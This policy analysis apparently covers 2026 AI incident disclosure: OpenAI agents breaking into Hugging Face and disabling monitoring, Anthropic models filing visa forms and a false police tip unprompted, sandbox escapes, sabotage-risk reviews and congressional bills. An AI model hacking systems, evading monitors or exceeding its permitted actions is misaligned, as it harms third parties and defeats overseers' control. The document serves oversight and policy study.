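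On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent OpenAI more pointed questions, and 22 sent a separate letter to Anthropic, whose agents had broken into the systems of three companies. The letter to OpenAI asked how the company monitored its agents during tests and whether they had evaded its controls. It too cited Reuters, which had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected during some earlier tests. Both letters called on Congress to hold hearings. The members could quote all of this publicly because they had received none of it in confidence.

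Whoever spoke to Reuters did so without the protection of SB 53, and gave Congress a better question than the company had.

### State prosecutors and the lawsuit

Attorneys general had less information than the White House could have asked for, but they could force OpenAI to produce more. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency. The office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, described OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype it never intended to release. This is a significant mistake for an overseer, because many reporting duties begin only at release.

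Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its technical report, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. A subpoena can require a company to hand over records it left out of its own account, such as messages showing who saw the June alert.

California began investigating after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and sued on 16 November. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

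Some of Bonta's evidence came from two of OpenAI's own publications. In early October the company had reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also complained that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, cited the technical and independent reports as proof of openness. He added that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the company had been sharing information with Bonta's office.

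Prescott described this drawback of candour for banks. A lawyer at another company could conclude from the complaint that it is safer to publish less. But OpenAI had limited freedom to stay silent. Hugging Face had already published its account and contacted the FBI, and it suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated. If OpenAI had kept quiet and investigators had traced the agents to it, the lawsuit would probably have been much worse.

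Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents had no victim who could notice them. When KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that had publicly admitted to models escaping containment. KQED pointed out that other developers might have had incidents they had not disclosed. Meta disclosed an incident in August.

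### The visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic's October disclosure concerned a much smaller mistake, in which a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. According to Hoefer, the State Department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government, along with several other things its models had done without instructions, including sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

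In the Philadelphia case, the model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery, like California's 15 days, would have changed little even if it had covered the case. The first visa applications date from May, so about five months passed before the public heard of them.

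The State Department and the police could each search their own records for similar events, but neither could tell whether Anthropic had found every case.

The main consequence was political. The Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. In a statement quoted by Stan, its leaders warned companies that "inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The reporting system that Emil Michael is due to build should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability".

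The task force's 120-day window runs until about 12 February 2027, so the system may not exist before then. If officials punish late notice without asking how hard a company looked for problems, the company with the weakest monitoring will have the least to report. Anthropic had come forward on its own before the statement went out, and other companies will have seen that it received a public warning in response. A private warning might have encouraged more reports, but the public would not have known whether anyone had responded.

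### The October guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) the day after the task force's first meeting. The guidance is voluntary, but Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal advice so far on securing the environments in which companies test AI models. Its ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies almost certainly started writing it before the visa applications became public. The break-in at Hugging Face more likely prompted it, since the guidance is about agents in training and testing.

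A control incident is one in which agents break their operator's limits without being instructed to. The category is much broader than California's critical safety incident because it requires neither harm nor a raised risk of catastrophe. The visa applications appear to qualify, although they would be very unlikely to have met California's threshold. The actions of OpenAI's agents in May and June very probably qualify too, at least as near-misses. A company following the guidance could have told the government weeks before anyone attacked Hugging Face, provided its staff had understood what they were seeing.

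If a criminal tricks an agent into misbehaving, by contrast, the event is not primarily a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent. The task force's reporting system is also supposed to cover jailbreaks. Hoefer treats the two efforts as complementary, with the task force looking at incidents of every kind and the guidance looking only at models that cross a boundary by themselves. Companies will still have to decide which events belong in which report and when an agent's actions are "significant" enough to count. The guidance asks each company to create its own severity scores and leaves a common scale for future work, so two companies could rate the same event differently.

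The reporting stage has three practices: coordinating with the affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The three cases show why a company might treat these as separate tasks.

- Hugging Face needed to know which of its systems the agents had entered, and OpenAI worked with it on the details. The public had no use for most of them.
- For the visa applications, the affected party was the government, so telling one meant telling the other.
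- Almost everyone who uses a computer could be an affected party if a widely used form of cryptography turns out to be weak. A company cannot tell all of them without telling attackers.

The guidance also advises companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Such a channel would have been useful to Hugging Face in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company had suspected an attack from a leading AI lab, but it and the lab did not speak until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

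Companies that follow the guidance will produce a detailed record, because they are supposed to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report. Hoefer argues that such records would help standards bodies, insurers and courts to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. But he warns that they would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, since they would show what engineers knew and when. He published that warning two weeks before California sued OpenAI. The guidance can't resolve this conflict, because it gives no legal protection to a company that writes an honest report.

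### Weaknesses in cryptography

In the third case, the government knows much more than the public does. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The New York Times then reported, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The agency has also called for upgraded cryptographic standards.

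On 5 December the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Secrecy has a stronger justification here than in the other two cases. Hugging Face could repair its own systems within days, but cryptographic methods are built into browsers, bank cards, power stations and satellites, and replacing one everywhere can take years. If the companies published an attack first, criminals could use it on any system that still relied on the method. An early private warning gives the people who write standards time to prepare a replacement.

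The NSA also employs many cryptographers, so it is well able to check the findings. As in the reputation case, a company has a commercial reason to say that its model can break codes, and an outsider can't test the claim. But if the NSA asked for the research to stop after hearing about the findings, it evidently took them seriously. The request is better evidence than anything in the companies' statement, although the public knows of it only through a news report.

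The same agency has a stake in the answer. It wants weak codes replaced in the government's own systems, but an unpatched weakness could help it read other countries' messages. Either aim could explain a request for silence, though the agency's call for better standards suggests that protection is at least part of the reason. To find out whether the agency was holding anything back, a legislator would need cryptographers who had security clearances but did not work for the agency, and few committees have any.

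Other people can't do much with what they know. A hospital security manager who hears that standards need an upgrade does not know which systems to replace first. A senator could vote for money to speed up the work, but could not explain to voters why one method needed replacing before another.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause at two American companies would delay the defenders while researchers elsewhere continued. The agency's best reply is that a short delay is worthwhile if it lets the most important systems change first. The two sides disagree about how soon someone else will find the same weaknesses, and knowing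 how hard they were for the companies to find would help answer that.

The findings belong to the companies, so the NSA had to ask for them. Officials could also apply pressure, as the June order to Anthropic had shown.

### The cases against the five tests

| Test | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New? | Yes. Hugging Face knew of the attack but not whose agents had carried it out | Yes. The State Department had the forms but not the explanation | Probably yes for the government. The public knows only that weaknesses exist |
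| Complete, with dissent? | Not at first. Earlier warnings emerged after five weeks, and the date of discovery is in dispute | Unknown. The explanation comes from Anthropic | Unknown outside the companies and the government |
| Checkable? | Partly. METR could study the agents but not how OpenAI responded | Partly. The department could match the forms | Yes by the NSA, no by independent cryptographers |
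| Lawful to discuss and use? | Yes. Legislators and prosecutors quoted it | Yes, once Anthropic published it | The broad facts, yes. The companies have restricted the details |
| Early enough? | No for preventing the attack. Yes for new rules and lawsuits | No for stopping the later applications. Yes for the reporting system | Apparently yes, if the companies are right that there is no immediate threat |
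| Known response | Letters from Congress, a subpoena, California's lawsuit | Demand for immediate disclosure, planned reporting system | Reported request for a pause, call for better standards |

Of the three, the cryptography disclosure had the best timing and expert checking, but the tightest limits on who may use it. The Hugging Face disclosures came after the damage, but they gave more people usable information. Each known response to them came from someone who had read public material, and the most forceful came from a state whose law had not required a report.

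### What three cases can't settle

The events differed in much more than the channel of disclosure. An attack on a company by AI agents acting without instructions to attack it would have attracted more attention than incomplete visa forms, whichever channel the developer had used. There have also been more than four months for letters and lawsuits to follow the Hugging Face case, but only days for the cryptography case. A closed hearing on cryptography next spring could change the last column of the table.

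Two companies account for all three cases, and both publish more about incidents than most of their competitors. Overseers may do worse with a developer that says little. Other disclosures in 2026 followed different routes. Nolan reported that Meta's model broke into another company's system after Irregular, a contractor, set up a test incorrectly. Meta therefore depended on its contractor for part of the story. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. The government had the logs because it ran the models itself, but it also had to explain its choice to give them internet access.

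A comparison like this can include only cases that somebody made public, which is its most serious limit. Suppose a developer privately tells CAISI that a filter is failing, the testers confirm it, and the company delays its launch by two weeks to repair it. As with the CIA plans that presidents quietly dropped, nothing would later reveal the warning unless somebody talked. Private warnings that failed can also stay hidden, at least until somebody gets hurt or sues, so the missing cases do not all count in favour of private disclosure.

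CAISSI or Michael's new system could reduce this uncertainty by recording how many private warnings arrive, how long each takes to reach someone with authority, and how many lead a company to change something. These figures would not reveal any flaw to an attacker, but nobody has published such figures.

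## Combining public, confidential and classified information

Besides publishing counts of private warnings, governments and companies can combine the channels, usually by giving different readers different versions of the same facts.

### Ways to join the channels

An agency can publish a report and put the secret material in a *classified annex*, a supplement that only people with clearance may read. An overseer in Senator Durbin's position can then quote the report and check it against the annex. The arrangement fails if the most important material is in the annex. In 2003 Congress published its inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 without 28 pages on possible Saudi support for the hijackers. The government kept those pages secret until 2016, although Bob Graham, who had co-chaired the inquiry, campaigned for their release.

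A company can publish a redacted report and give the full text to an independent reviewer, who then says publicly whether the missing passages matter. Without a reviewer, readers can't tell whether a redaction was prudent or just convenient for the company. SB 53 requires a company to explain its redactions in general terms, but doesn't require it to show the hidden text to anyone outside.

Delayed publication protects information that is dangerous only for a time. Security researchers often give a vendor 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing it, because the details are much less useful to attackers once most users have installed the fix. Somebody has to set the end date in advance, or the company can always find a reason to wait longer.

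Anonymised totals let outsiders see whether anyone is using a confidential channel, but they are hard to interpret in an industry with so few companies. If California reported three critical safety incidents in a year and two of them happened at the same developer, that developer could work out that its competitors had only one between them. A legislator couldn't tell whether the incidents were concentrated at one company or spread across three.

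No version of a report will include facts that the company has not noticed or written down. To find them, an overseer needs auditors or government evaluators inside the company who can question staff and read the logs.

### Anthropic's sabotage report and its reviewers

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, for example by quietly corrupting safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models in use that summer, chiefly Claude Opus 4, was very low but not zero. It redacted some passages in the public version but let the nonprofit METR read the full text and publish its own review.

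According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, Anthropic gave METR "pre-existing internal materials" in addition to the report, and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. Such materials are useful to a reviewer because they were not written to persuade one.

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but thought that some of the supporting arguments and evidence were weak. An overseer who read both documents would learn which parts of Anthropic's case an outside expert doubted, which a system card rarely reveals. But Anthropic chose the documents METR saw, so METR could judge whether the conclusion followed from them but not whether they left out something important. The review came about five months after Anthropic released Opus 4, too late to influence the release.

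METR has since reviewed Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It has also written a risk report itself, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call this the first assessment of internal-use risk to cover several companies. An overseer can learn more from it than from four separate company reports, because the same people assessed all four companies.

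In another exercise, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have described these in a report, because it did not know about them.

### A proposal for models that companies use themselves

California law requires summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of AI models, but it doesn't set minimum requirements for what the summaries contain. Charnock and colleagues propose what companies should disclose about internally deployed models, and which information should go in a public report and which in a confidential one. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. A definition limited to unreleased models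 would miss a released model that helps to train its successor.

| Subject | Example of a question | Suitable for the public report | For regulators or trusted reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from those on sale? | Broad differences, if necessary after a short delay | Exact computing power devoted to internal use |
| Use | How long do models work without human direction? | The general kinds of task | Which parts of the training process use them, and how independently |
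| Safeguards | Has the company tried to get a model past its monitors? | How it trains models to behave, and an outline of its monitoring | How specific monitors work, and where they failed |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? | Main policies | Details of who has access, and of audits |

The confidential report could go to a regulator, such as California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU AI Office, or to a reviewer such as METR. For companies that can't answer everything, the paper gives priority to four questions:

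- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the system that trains its best models does a human expert review, and how?

An official who doubts a company's summary could use this list today, because SB 53 doesn't stop the state from asking for more. In the water-plant example, the list would have prompted officials to ask about the engineers' use of the unfiltered model.

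The paper recommends a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. This would close the three-month gap in SB 53's default schedule, but the company would have to decide which changes are significant. Charnock and colleagues mention a stricter rule that would require a company to update its report whenever something invalidated its published argument for the model's safety. They worry that frequent triggers would tempt companies to rush the reports.

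Publication carries some real risks. A company that reveals it has moved most of its computing power to internal research may push its competitors to do the same. METR has also warned that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. The paper proposes putting sensitive details in the confidential report, but for now it would let companies decide which details are sensitive. A company could therefore answer all the questions and still keep any embarrassing answers private.

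### One finding in three layers

Suppose the two testers who doubted the filter in the water-plant example make 200 attempts to get past it with tricks a casual user might know, and succeed 4 times. They then make 200 attempts with more skilled methods and succeed 90 times. The company could truthfully publish that its filter stopped 98 per cent of casual attempts without revealing that it stopped only 55 per cent of the skilled ones.

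| Layer | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The company | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial software. The filter stops most casual attempts, but skilled testers often beat it. Two testers disagreed with the company's rating of the risk. Engineers use the model without the filter. |
| Regulator-only | The company | The test logs and both success rates, the names of the vulnerable products, the testers' objections and their manager's reply, and the number of engineers with unfiltered access |
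| Classified | The NSA | A foreign intelligence service is mapping the same plants, and how the agency knows |

The company can add the product names to the public layer once the plants have installed repairs. It should keep the testers' disagreement in the public layer, because the disagreement gives attackers little help and could change a legislator's mind.

The classified information is also relevant to the company's own risk rating, which did not consider a foreign intelligence service. The NSA may be unable to explain this to uncleared staff, but it could tell them to assume that a skilled, well-funded attacker will try. Intelligence agencies already put such advice below a *tear line* on secret reports, so that people without clearance can read it without learning the source.

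Someone has to read all three layers to check that they agree. Neither the company nor the NSA should do this alone, since each wrote part of the material. A cleared member of CAISSI's staff could do it, or a specialist at one of the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to involve in the NSA's benchmark. The checker would compare four things:

1. Does the public text reach the same conclusion as the fuller versions?
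2. Does it express the same degree of confidence?
3. Does it mention the disagreement?
4. Would any secret fact change what a reader ought to do?

The 2002 public paper on Iraq's weapons would have failed the second and third checks. The Senate committee made that comparison, but published it 21 months after the paper, when the war had begun. For an AI model, the checker would have to finish before launch and publish a signed statement with the report. If the checker disagreed with the public text, one sentence saying so would reveal no secret and would give a committee a good reason to ask for a closed session.

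### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors under the accord they signed with President Trump in September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must also set up an internal team to monitor its models. The accord has no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

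A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. What overseers learn will depend on what the auditor may read and who receives the findings. If the findings go only to the company's board, officials will know that an audit took place and little else. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title. METR, for example, had access to plenty of records at OpenAI but no remit to find out when the company knew about the attack.

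Auditors may also go easy on a company that hires them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently.

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill with a weaker protection, which would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would forbid a bonus for a good report, but apparently would not stop a company from changing evaluators after a bad one. An evaluator that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years has $8 million in future fees at stake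 when it writes its first report.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that these incentives matter a great deal. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants for which they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

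The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Repeating a measurement is also easier on a chimney than on an AI company's monitoring system. But a government could make the other two changes to AI audits at little expense by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

Government evaluators have no fees to lose, but they can still become too close to a company. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and reported that examiners tended to defer to the banks they supervised. Evaluators who spend years in an AI company's offices may come to share its assumptions or hope to work there, so an agency would need to rotate them. Government evaluators also answer to politicians, and if their superiors want a launch to go ahead, they may be under as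 much pressure as a private auditor.

### The three bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a day after three members of the House released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

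| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates | Government staff inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by government | A licence before release | No binding federal safety standards |

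The MONITOR Act would deal most directly with a company that discloses nothing, because a developer could not get a licence without submitting evidence. The regulator would still need enough staff to judge that evidence. A marked-up copy of OpenAI's policy blueprint on the website of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, that its testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISSI's capacity to keep up with new models.

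The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most direct access to information. Evaluators would test models before the company's own staff used them, whereas Executive Order 14409 offers a voluntary review shortly before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would also let the agency limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to know how much computing power the company devoted to internal research and how much of the work people still reviewed. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose these figures, among others.

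A power to block models needs inspections and penalties, or companies will hide problems. Evaluators inside the companies could do the inspections. The sponsors of the proposed AI safety legislation also plan civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders almost at once. For much of those 18 months, the government could stop a model but would have no evaluators in place to advise it when to do so. It would have to rely on tips, as it apparently did before the June order to Anthropic.

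The FRONTIER Act requires the least of companies. Without binding federal standards, verifiers would need something else to check companies against. If they used each company's own framework, they would face the same kind of ambiguous wording as the Midas Project did. Supporters of the July version saw flexibility as an advantage. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argued in a release carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better.

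Competition could improve verifiers' methods if the government or the public chose the verifiers. If developers choose, verifiers may compete to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done. The marked-up blueprint notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one run by a new private industry.

All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so California could keep its own reporting rules. The Great American AI Act, a draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,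 or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

The draft would require evaluators who find an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Under that wording, an evaluator who found the danger on the third day of a 60-day assessment could wait until day 63 to report it. Starting the 72 hours at the discovery would prevent this.

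An earlier Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to offer standardised and classified testing of AI systems. The department's scientists could compare a model's answers with secret weapons data, which most private verifiers could not lawfully see.

These bills are unlikely to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Before then, the sponsors could decide who besides the Commerce Department should receive the evaluators' findings. If the findings went only to the department, the congressional committees would know no more about them than they now know about CAISI's tests. A regular report to the committees, with a classified annex, would prevent this.

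### Cost, leaks and excessive redaction

If the government placed 12 evaluators inside each of six companies, at $300,000 a person, it would spend $21.6 million a year before buying computing power. That is more than twice CAISSI's present budget, though tiny beside what the companies spend on a single model. Written reports cost less. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide how to report on them, but they didn't estimate it. A company can save money, and make contradictions between versions less likely, by preparing one full file and redacting it to make the public version.

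Every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. If five organisations hold a file and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is almost 10 per cent. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive files on the company's premises without taking copies, as bank regulators now plan to do with some files.

The structure of a layered report can reveal sensitive information. If the report on water software has a classified annex and the report on hospital software does not, an attacker may guess that the government is more worried about water software. An agency could avoid this by attaching a classified annex to every report, even if some contained only a note that there was nothing to add.

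Excessive redaction is hard to prevent because the people who know what a passage reveals are often the people it embarrasses. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted in April 2014 to publish the summary of its study of CIA interrogations, and the CIA helped decide what to black out. The committee's chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, objected in August that the redactions hid facts supporting the committee's conclusions, and the two sides argued until December. The committee could keep objecting because it had the full text and its own political authority.

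A private reviewer of an AI company's report has only the rights its contract provides, and OpenAI's agreement with METR left most redaction decisions to OpenAI. A better contract would let the reviewer say publicly that a redaction changes the report's meaning, without revealing the hidden text. It would also set a deadline for the company to publish. The company could still refuse to sign such a contract unless a law required it.
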